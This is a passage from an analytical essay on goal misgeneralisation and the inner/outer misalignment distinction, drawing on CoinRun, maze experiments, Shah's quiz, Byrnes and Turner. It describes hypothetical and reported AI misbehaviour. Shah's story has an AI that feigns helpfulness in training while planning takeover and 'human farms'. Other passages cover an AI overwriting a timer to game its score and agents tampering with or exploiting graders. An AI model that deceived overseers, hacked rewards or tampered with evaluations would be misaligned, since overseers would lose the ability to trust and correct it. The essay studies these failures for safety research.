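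There may be many more than two candidates. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting what AI systems will be motivated by, lists three kinds of motive that could produce the same optimal behaviour in training but would lead to different behaviour in deployment: wanting reward or something close to it, wanting power later and performing well to get it, and a patchwork of habits that happen to score well.

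Sometimes maximising one goal also maximises another, but not the reverse. Suppose each training maze has a red door and a green door, and either earns the reward. An agent that always seeks red earns full reward. So does an agent that goes to the nearest door, even though that door is often green. Here we can expect a well-trained agent to maximise "reach a door" but not necessarily "reach something red", so the first condition favours doors. But the red-seeking agent already earns full reward, so it has no incentive to change. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, which means the situation cannot expose the proxy.

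### When the tie is almost exact

Now suppose a small share α of the training mazes contain a blue door and a red object. An agent that seeks red things scores 1 − α on average, and one that seeks doors scores 1. In the limit, the first condition picks out doors as the objective however small α is. But real training stops at a policy that is only close to the best, and when α is 1%, the red-seeking agent scores only 0.01 less than the best policy.

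Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that training guarantees only a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal make up a share α ≤ ε of training, then some policy meets this guarantee but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If those situations make up a share β of deployment and the policy loses more than C in each, it loses more than βC overall. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether a given network will learn it, which depends on the solutions its training favours.

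Their experiments suggest that networks often do. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on a fixed distribution, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar task where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered that percentage slightly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found that 2% was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles to a coin. These are small game worlds, and the results vary enough that there is little reason to expect one threshold for all tasks.

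The same paper covers a whole range of situations by having the trainer minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising average reward on a fixed distribution. Regret is the shortfall from the best reward available in a situation. An adversary looks for mazes in which the current policy does badly and adds them to training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best on any deployment distribution over the same mazes. This supports the wide reading of "maximise y", but only if the trainer can produce the distinguishing mazes and has a reward signal that is reliable in them.

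In practice the adversaries were imperfect. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in every task at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but it calculated the best achievable reward in each maze exactly, which most trainers can't do. When it used estimates instead, it did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests.

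### Can the speaker repair the claim?

The least demanding repair keeps the first condition on the training distribution and requires the speaker to state that distribution, C, including its frequencies, and the changed distribution, C′. The speaker must also give a reason for naming y that does not depend on the system's success in training, where y and z tie.

CoinRun meets these demands. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and in a random accessible place in the test. The reward function gave 10 for reaching the coin, wherever it was, and nothing for anything else, which is an independent reason to name "reach the coin" as y. Langosco and colleagues found that the trained agent usually ignored the moved coin and ran competently to the end. The claim of inner misalignment is therefore definite enough to dispute, for example by proposing another explanation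 of why the agent ran to the end.

The hospital system shows that the repair is not enough by itself. The distributions are stated, and y is the number of correct diagnoses. In the second hospital the system answers "no cancer" and is wrong 60% of the time, when it could be wrong only 40%. A critic could invent a proxy for any system that fails after a shift, such as "correct diagnoses at the first hospital" for this one. If such proxies counted, the second condition would cover every generalisation error, including those of systems with nothing like a goal. The speaker therefore needs evidence for the proxy beyond the drop in performance.

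C′ also needs justification. If the speaker picks it after searching for a failure, Kosoy's point applies, and the search would have found one in any system. A failure is informative if the speaker instead fixes the range of conditions beforehand, for example as the mazes the agent is likely to meet.

The reason for naming y may also not cover every situation in C′. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. The training reward was for a yellow line, and neither object is one. They call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) describes the general problem that, after a large shift, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward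 function, even for human judges. Hubinger similarly conceded of his own limit that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the reward function is not well defined. Someone who says the agent should have gone to the red line has to explain why shape mattered more than colour, and nothing in the training mazes would settle that.

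## Which objective is the system being compared with?

In CoinRun, a speaker can specify y by citing the code, which gives 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it is. For many other systems, "what it was trained to maximise" could refer to several objectives, and an agent may pursue one while ignoring the rest.

### Four candidates for y

Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* discusses an agent that learns to fetch gold coins in mazes. In a variation on that example, the designers want gold coins, but they write a rule that gives a score of 1 for touching any coin, because every coin they own is gold. A computer in a locked cupboard applies the rule and stores the score. After training, the designers move the agent to a room that contains a gold coin, a silver coin and the computer, with the cupboard now open. An attempt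 ends when the agent reaches any of these three, and an agent that reaches the computer types in a score of a million.

The speaker could take y to be what the designers want, the reward function as they wrote it, the scores the agent received in training, or the physical event of a high score being recorded.

| Candidate for y | Agent takes the gold coin | Agent takes the silver coin | Agent types in a score |
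|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers want (gold coins) | Maximises y | Does not | Does not |
| The written reward function (any coin) | Maximises y | Maximises y | Does not |
| The scores given in training | No score exists | No score exists | No score exists |
| The recording of a high score | Does not | Does not | Maximises y |

The agent that takes the silver coin does what the written rule rewards, so on the usual definition this is outer misalignment, because the designers forgot to mention gold. Someone who takes y to be gold coins can call the same agent inner misaligned, because it learned "touch a coin" as a proxy. The agent that types in a score is inner misaligned with the written rule, but it is the only agent that maximises the recorded score. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts such tampering in a separate category, since neither label seems quite right.

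Training gives no basis for choosing between these candidates. Every coin was gold and the cupboard was locked, so all four agreed throughout, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" agreed in the mazes. The speaker has to choose y for some other reason and say which candidate it is.

The designers' aim is often the hardest candidate to state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about the best means. A designer who wants healthy patients might reward a system for prescribing a drug that the designer wrongly believes is effective. A system that cured patients some other way would then earn little reward, even though it achieved what the designer wanted.

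### Rohin Shah's quiz

Shah tested the distinction on more than ten full-time alignment researchers and published the result in January 2023. He gave them two stories about an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each request and merge it if it is useful, and the AI gets a reward for every merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly.

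In the shorter story, the deployed AI builds "human farms", where captive people spend all day merging requests that only add useless print statements. In the longer story, the AI had noticed during training that it was being trained, and it wrote useful code to make people think it was helpful while it was already planning to take over and build the farms.

A majority called the shorter story outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the longer one inner misalignment, even though the longer story is the shorter one with more detail. Anyone who is sure that the added details make the longer story an inner failure should at least call the shorter one ambiguous, because those details might be true of it too.

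The answers can be reconciled if they were best guesses. A researcher who counts hidden deception as inner and everything else as outer would guess "outer" for the shorter story if they thought hidden deception was less than 50% likely. One commenter said he had thought about it roughly this way. Shah doubted that this explained most of the answers, because he expected people who read the shorter story to find deception reasonably likely.

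Shah suspected that people were responding to the way he told the stories. A description of the training process sounds like an outer failure, and a description of the model's thoughts sounds like an inner one, although most serious failures involve both. Some people may also use "inner" to mean deliberate deception. The quiz was informal, and Shah gave no exact counts. He added that the researchers changed their minds quickly in discussion, so he was much less confident that they would be confused given time to think.

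### Sorting failures by objective, by feedback and by cause

Shah then looked for a definition that would classify the stories consistently. An objective-based classification distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is the one the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what happens. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

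Applying this to the human farms requires saying what the design objective was. If it was the quality of the code as a programmer would judge it, the AI failed to pursue it, but if it was the probability that a programmer merges the request, the AI pursued it very successfully. The two objectives gave the same rewards in training. They differ on what reward a useless print statement "would have" earned, which depends on whether one imagines a free programmer reading it or a captive one clicking the button.

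Classifying failures by generalisation avoids that question. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. The speaker must then define good feedback. It could mean rewarding good outputs and no bad ones, or rewarding good outputs only when the system chose them for good reasons. Under the stricter definition, the programmers in the longer story gave bad feedback, because they rewarded useful code that the AI wrote to deceive them.

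| Definition | Shorter story | Longer story |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, with y as code quality judged by a free programmer | Inner | Inner |
| By objective, with y as the probability of a merge | Outer | Outer |
| By feedback, judging outputs alone | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback, judging outputs and reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

None of these definitions yields "outer" for the shorter story and "inner" for the longer one, which is how the researchers tended to answer.

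Shah saw a practical advantage in the feedback definition because it helps engineers choose a fix. They can repair the feedback after an outer failure, and broaden the training data or change how the system generalises after an inner one. Under the objective-based definition, an "outer" failure may consist entirely of wrong rewards for situations that never came up in training, so correcting those rewards would not change the trained system. A commenter objected that the feedback definition does not cover a catastrophe that happens during training. Shah answered that one can pick the moment when the system begins to carry out its plan and count everything before it as training.

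Real failures may involve both bad feedback and bad generalisation. Ngo classifies them by their primary cause, either incorrect rewards or the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the bad behaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and clearly inner if the bias was so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have helped. Ngo admits that the boundary moves as people get better at assigning rewards. For example, researchers who learned to reward a network for what happens inside it could prevent failures that they cannot prevent now, and those failures would become outer ones. Shah thought the idea an improvement but hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause.

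Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort every failure into one of the two categories. Some failures are easy to classify. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, which is a clear fault in the reward. The CoinRun failure is a clear fault in generalisation. For the rest, Shah would rather discuss the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not. He still found it useful to divide a plan for building aligned AI into separate jobs, such as providing good feedback and finding situations in which the system would act badly. Even there he would avoid the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", because they seem to mislead people.

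The forum post *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes instead to decide in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. For example, designers of a narrow system feel that they should not have to write a penalty for kidnapping or supply training examples of it, but for a general AI, kidnapping is in scope. If the designers of the pull-request system had agreed that the reward function must cover coercion, the human farms would be an outer failure. The label then depends on what people have agreed, so two teams with different agreements could classify the same system differently without either being wrong.

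### Steven Byrnes's narrower distinction

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends the distinction between outer and inner misalignment for systems whose reward depends only on their external behaviour. When such a system ends up trying to do something other than what its designer intended, he calls the failure outer if the system was rewarded in training for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. He calls it inner if the system did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded.

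Both of Shah's stories are inner failures by this definition, because the AI was never rewarded during training for acting against the programmers' intentions. Applying the definition doesn't require deciding what a captive programmer's click is worth, because Byrnes compares the scores actually given with the behaviour the designer wanted at the time, and both are on record or at least open to inspection.

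By his definition, a reward function also cannot be improved if it already gives reward exactly when the behaviour is right. Any other reward based on behaviour would sometimes reward wrong behaviour or fail to reward right behaviour. The designers may still need to change the environment or add new kinds of situation, but rewriting the reward function would not help.

The restriction to external behaviour is essential. If the reward also depended on the system's thoughts, a good grader would withhold it from useful code written to deceive, and rewarding "the right thing for the wrong reasons" would be a grading error. Byrnes accepts that "inner" and "outer" would then stop being meaningful terms. He also thinks that training an advanced AI on external behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan, so the distinction he defends applies to systems he hopes nobody will build. Shah replied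 that the distinction could also apply when the reward depends on thoughts, if good feedback were defined to include the system's reasons. Shah's objection was that most real cases are mixtures, and that nobody can say how many mistaken rewards make a failure outer rather than inner.

Byrnes also discusses agents that plan with a learned value function, which estimates how good each plan is. Programmers may write a code comment saying that the value function is "supposed to" predict reward. The comment explains why they designed the update rule as they did, but the machine never executes it. The estimates will probably be accurate in familiar situations and inaccurate in unfamiliar ones. So even someone who can read the source code has to analyse the learning rule before expecting the system to come to favour whatever earns reward.

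### Scores that nobody ever gave

A reward function written in code assigns a number to every situation it can process, including many that never occur in training. Suppose an agent learns to cross a grid to reach a goal. The function would give +100 for stepping on lava, but no lava appears in training. Later the agent encounters lava and walks through it.

A commenter on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* used this case against definitions that judge a reward function only on the training data. On that data, the function encourages good behaviour, so it counts as outer aligned. The function also gives the agent's walk through the lava a high score, so the agent counts as inner aligned. By these definitions nothing has gone wrong, even though the designers didn't want the agent to walk through lava.

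If the +100 is changed to −100, an otherwise identical run produces the same agent, which walks through the same lava, as with the rewards for doors and for red things. The failure is now inner because the agent's behavior conflicts with its reward function, whereas with +100 it was outer because the behavior matched a bad reward function. A commenter on Shah's quiz concluded that such values cannot sensibly classify anything. Designers often know what reward they would have given, since they can run the code or ask the human graders, but that hypothetical reward had no effect on the model.

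The argument also applies to CoinRun, where the reward for a coin in an unusual place had no influence on the agent either. If unused scores cannot classify a failure, then the failure in CoinRun cannot be classified, although nearly everyone treats it as a clear case.

That conclusion goes too far. The unused scores cannot explain how the agent turned out, but we can still judge the agent against them, just as an examiner can mark a pupil's answers against a key that the pupil never saw.

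Unused scores also have practical consequences if training continues. If the designers add lava to the grid, the agent will learn to avoid it under the function that scores it −100 and to seek it out under the one that scores it +100. The designers only need to broaden the training data in the first case, but in the second they must correct the function first. The commenter is right that the number in the file did not produce the behaviour, so anyone who wants to name the cause should look at the scores actually given. But someone comparing the agent with a function may use the whole function, provided that it was specified beforehand.

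Even when a reward function is written in code, it can be unclear what counts as part of it. In a case raised in the replies to Turner (2025), *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, an AI had to minimise the time that a function took to run, and it overwrote the timer to return zero. If the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, the AI earned its high score under the reward function as written, but if the timer is part of the reward function, the AI tampered with the reward function itself. One reply favoured treating the timer as an input but granted that there would be edge cases.

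When human graders supply the reward, no file defines it. Another commenter on the quiz said that the score for a pull request could be defined either by the judgement programmers reach in normal circumstances or by the physical process that ends in a click on the merge button. He preferred the physical definition, and thought the designers had left the reward ill-defined, which made both stories mainly failures of specification. He thought that distinguishing between specifying a reward and learning an adequate policy was really useful only where the designers have a programmed rule whose results on new cases are clear and agreed.

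### Different reward functions with the same best policies

Even a complete and unambiguous rule does not single out one y. Take a reward function R and add a bonus for every move from a state s to a state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ, called a potential, is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. Engineers call such additions reward shaping and use them to guide a learner towards distant rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged.

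To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over T steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total for every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy that was 3 points better than another remains 3 points better.

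Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the potential is 10 beside a door and 0 one step further away. A step towards the door earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. A step back loses 10 points, which are discounted to 9 because the loss comes one step later. Walking back and forth therefore earns nothing. If the designers had rewarded the approach with 9 points without penalising the retreat, the agent could have collected points forever. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

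An agent falls short of the best policy for R exactly when it falls short of the best policy for R + F. A speaker can therefore specify y only up to a class of equivalent reward functions. This doesn't weaken the claim, because functions in the same class have the same best policies in new environments too. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are not equivalent, because they diverge when a door is blue.

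Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change which policies are best unless one assumes more about the environment. The online notes *Reward Shaping* add that this converse relies on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, so more reward functions may turn out to be equivalent in a particular environment. The notes *Inverse RL* observe that anyone who infers a reward function from behaviour meets the same ambiguity, since many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy.

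Outside the equivalent class, an approximate reward function is seldom safe to optimize strongly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that leaving terms out of the true reward or ignoring fine distinctions usually fails to produce such a proxy. So it matters whether y is what the designers want or the rule they wrote, even when the rule looks like a slightly simplified version of what they want.

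The equivalence concerns the best policies, not the course of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting its table of estimates at different values, taken from the potential. If one learner receives the bonus and another starts from the altered table, they receive different scores throughout, but for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. If y means the literal list of scores, we would have to assign different objectives to two learners that always act alike.

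### Turner's view that reward does not name a goal

Everything so far assumes that a reward function is the right sort of thing to compare a system with. Turner (2022) denies this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, and makes the conceptual claim that reward does not express how good an outcome is. Turner compares reward to a chisel because it changes the network, and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that it no longer sounds like something an agent would naturally want.

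Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a thought about the button. Pressing it would also make the robot care less about rubbish, so its present values give it a reason to leave the button alone.

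In this essay, a "reward optimiser" is an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the room with the coins, it would go to the computer. Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching red things in mazes with red doors, as much as it selects for high reward. This is a reply to the common argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward.

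He thinks the argument fails even if it appeals to convergence theorems, since an agent would have to try everything to meet their exploration requirements. He says a person who learned that way would be forced to cross the world to take cocaine once the drug's high value had spread back through their estimates. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include PPO.

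Turner's essay against the split between inner and outer alignment applies this to the plan of writing down a good objective and making an AI care about it. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, and nobody would call the trained dog misaligned for standing up rather than just lifting its paws. On Turner's view, engineers may likewise use rewards that do not resemble the result they want.

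Turner objects separately to making an AI care about evaluations. An agent that wants diamonds will choose plans that produce diamonds, but one that wants a high rating from a grader of diamond plans will choose whatever plans the grader overrates. A very capable agent will search for such errors. Turner is 95% confident that any outer objective will have inputs that exploit it in this way.

He argues that no outer objective can be aligned if y is the recorded score. Someone who can alter a device that produces high numbers when good things happen can make it produce even higher numbers, so the actions that maximise its output include tampering. A penalty for tampering would not prevent this if the evaluation looks far enough ahead, because the agent would incur the penalty for a few steps and receive the inflated score for the rest of time.

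### Replies to Turner

Some of the disagreement is about words. A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that it already made Turner's basic point. The paper's account of deception only makes sense if reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, and the paper called reward an "objective" as a matter of terminology. Another commenter recommended separating the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. Collman's two conditions need both targets, because the first condition is about where the algorithm leads and the second is about what the policy pursues.

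Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the prediction. An agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by doing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first objective over time. He thought Turner's robot would avoid this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Suppose graders give 1 to a bad answer and 0 to a good one in 3% of training tasks. An agent that predicts the graders then scores an average of 0.03 more per task than an agent that always gives the good answer. As with the rare blue doors, such a small difference may or may not affect what a real training run produces.

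The choice of algorithm also matters. The 2024 forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern defended reward as the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. A reviewer of Turner's essay on the inner/outer split accepted that reward only shapes a network, but concluded from this that designers have even less control over the result than they had thought.

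By December 2025, Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still held that when such models are seen cheating, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program, they are meeting a specification in an unintended way, not pursuing the signal itself. One respondent asked why the difference should matter. When he says that an AI wants reward, he means that it does whatever would make the *untampered* reward function give a higher score. That function is the written rule in the table of candidates, not the recorded number. Another respondent answered that the difference changes what to worry about, because the designers of a system that truly pursues the signal should concentrate on protecting the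 mechanism that produces it.

Under Turner's objection, a speaker can still compare a system with a reward function, but can't assume that training on the function is enough to make it the system's intended goal. The choice of y then matters a great deal, as his own argument about people shows. He calls human values inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward circuitry, although he says in a footnote that he no longer thinks in those terms and uses them only to communicate. He says the values match neither the goals that the circuitry supposedly represents nor its literal output. If reward signals represent no goals, only the literal output is left as y, and someone must still show that a brain's learning would lead it to maximise that output.

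## How can one show that a system pursues a proxy?

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This result is equally consistent with an agent that aims for coins but has lost some of its skill and an agent that never aims for coins but often runs into them.

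The second condition is that the system falls short of y because it pursues z. Showing this requires evidence that the system still acts competently under C′ and of what it achieves by doing so.

### What a low score leaves open

To see how often an agent would get the coin by accident, Armstrong and colleagues wrote a crude policy that picks at random among three rightward moves. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which they think may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also watched it run past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

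Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and then made the coin invisible during testing. The agent earned almost the same reward as before. An agent that steers towards coins should do worse when it can't see them, so this result is better evidence than the score alone. The result may differ between agents. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed moved coins less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so it may have responded to them a little.

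A score far below that of a random policy can be evidence that an agent is competently pursuing a proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it steered skilfully around obstacles and kept following the partner despite the repeated penalties, scoring far below a random policy. An incompetent agent would rarely do that badly, because wandering earns roughly nothing.

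"Low" also needs a standard of comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theorists often compare a system with the best possible policy, although a system can fall short of the best and still do good. They propose comparing it with not deploying the system. In CoinRun, no agent means no coins collected, so an agent that collects 59% of them does better than no agent. The second condition uses the more demanding of the two standards, max J(C′).

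### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by asking which of two hypotheses better predicts the system's behaviour. One is that the system is an agent, meaning a policy that optimises some reward function. The other is that it is a device, a policy that maps inputs to actions without optimising anything in particular. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one test run. The two hypotheses give it these probabilities:

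p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first formula takes the probability that a policy optimising a reward function R would produce the trajectory, and averages it over the candidate reward functions using weights η_agt(R) that the researcher chooses beforehand. The second does the same for candidate devices d. Langosco and colleagues call these averages the agent mixture and the device mixture.

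By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same ingredients show which reward function the policy appears to optimise, which they call its behavioural objective:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

The definition was tested on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each candidate goal was to reach one particular accessible square, and all of these goals had equal weight. An agent heads for its goal but makes some share ε of its moves at random, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. A device detects only what kind of square lies ahead of it, such as a wall or the goal, and looks up its next move in a table.

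| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller negative logarithm means a better prediction. When the agent walks to the old place, the agent hypothesis makes its path more probable than the device hypothesis does by a factor of

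e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9 ≈ 8 million.

The agent earns low reward, so this is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that walks to the new place looks just as goal-directed, but it earns full reward and has not failed.

For the wandering agent, the factor is e^(69 − 72) ≈ 0.05, or about 20 to 1 in favour of "device". (If both hypotheses start out equally likely, "agent" has a probability of 0.047. Rounding in the two logarithms can explain why the table has 0.0674.) This result is much weaker than the others. A given sequence of fifty random moves in four directions has a probability of (1/4)^50, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. So neither hypothesis predicted the wandering better than random guessing, and the factor favours "device" because "agent" did slightly worse.

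Langosco and colleagues generated all these trajectories with rules they wrote rather than with trained networks. The test shows that the calculation sorts cases correctly when the researchers already know the answers. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful set of weights over objectives is hard to define. For CoinRun and their other games, they proposed a likely proxy and looked for behaviour that fitted it.

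### What a little tuning would bring out

Shah and colleagues offer a rival definition that does not need reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a test setting if:

- the model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch, for example by using a better prompt or a short period of extra training. They call this account of capability provisional because "quickly" has no exact meaning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Their definition covers image classifiers as well as agents, and they cite a classifier that was meant to detect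 malignant skin lesions but responded to the rulers in the photographs.

The two definitions give different results for a CoinRun agent whose camera filters out coins. In training it runs right and earns full reward. When the coin moves, it still runs skilfully to the right and misses the coin. If its play looks more like an agent's than a device's, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no quick tuning can make the agent steer towards something it can't detect. Collman's two conditions give the same result as Langosco and colleagues' definition, since they concern what the system learned to pursue and not whether it could easily have pursued something else. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition is more useful to an engineer, who would need to repair the camera before trying to change the goal.

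The real CoinRun agent can see the coin, and a further experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that it needs little tuning to go for it. After the usual 200 million steps of training, they gave a similar agent another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. For the extra training, their own algorithm inferred two candidate rewards, and a person chose the one for coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

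Researchers sometimes apply the label "goal misgeneralisation" too freely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to an agent trained on a small grid with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. When the goal or the lava moves, the agent "gets stuck". If that means it no longer gets anywhere, neither definition applies, because the agent is not doing anything competently. An agent that walked reliably to the old corner would be a much better example.

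### Game experiments from 2022

In every CoinRun training level, the coin lay beside a wall at the right end. The agent could therefore have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right. That rules out "reach the wall" as a description of what the agent does.

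But the network also produces a value estimate, a prediction of future reward that the learning algorithm uses to improve the policy. This estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and it fell after the agent had passed through. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Since the policy moved right while the value estimate peaked at the wall, anyone making a claim about "the proxy the system learned" has to specify whether they mean the policy's or the value estimate's.

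Changing the training levels gives a different kind of evidence. Langosco and colleagues improved the agent's performance by moving the coin in just 2% of levels, and it improved further as they moved the coin more often. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere. Such large effects from small changes are easy to explain if the original agent had learned to run right because nothing in training discouraged it, but they would be surprising if it had lacked the skill to reach moved coins.

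However, an agent can keep pursuing a proxy even when some of its training examples separate the proxy from the goal. In one maze game, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In their game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already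 carrying and could not help it open chests.

A system can pursue a proxy to some degree, as one agent did in *Monster Gridworld*, a game by Shah and colleagues. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up shields earns no points. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth having, and then tested it on games of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters early in these longer games, which makes shields useless. This agent kept collecting them even then, at the expense of apples. It shifted somewhat towards apples, but less than an agent trained on long games, so Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields"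 and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem almost completely.

### Checking the proxy's own score

In their 2025 study of minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a routine measurement. They count a level as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly by the true goal. Not every such policy has to do badly, because the cheese may lie on one of the mouse's routes to the corner. One corner-seeking mouse might then pick it up in passing, while another taking a different route would miss it.

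The researchers took two further measurements to rule out incompetence. They checked the trained mouse's reward in ordinary levels, which was almost always high. They also scored its behaviour in the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the goal, for example by giving a point when it first reached the corner. This score, which they never used in training, was high where the true reward was low. They could not easily define a proxy reward for keys and chests, so they counted how many keys the mouse carried on average. No test level had more than three chests, so carrying more than three keys served no purpose.

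This check is far easier than the calculation with agents and devices, but it works only if someone has already thought of the right proxy. The experiments also don't show how often proxies arise on their own. In the dish task, the researchers fed the dish's position to the network six times over to get a clearer case.

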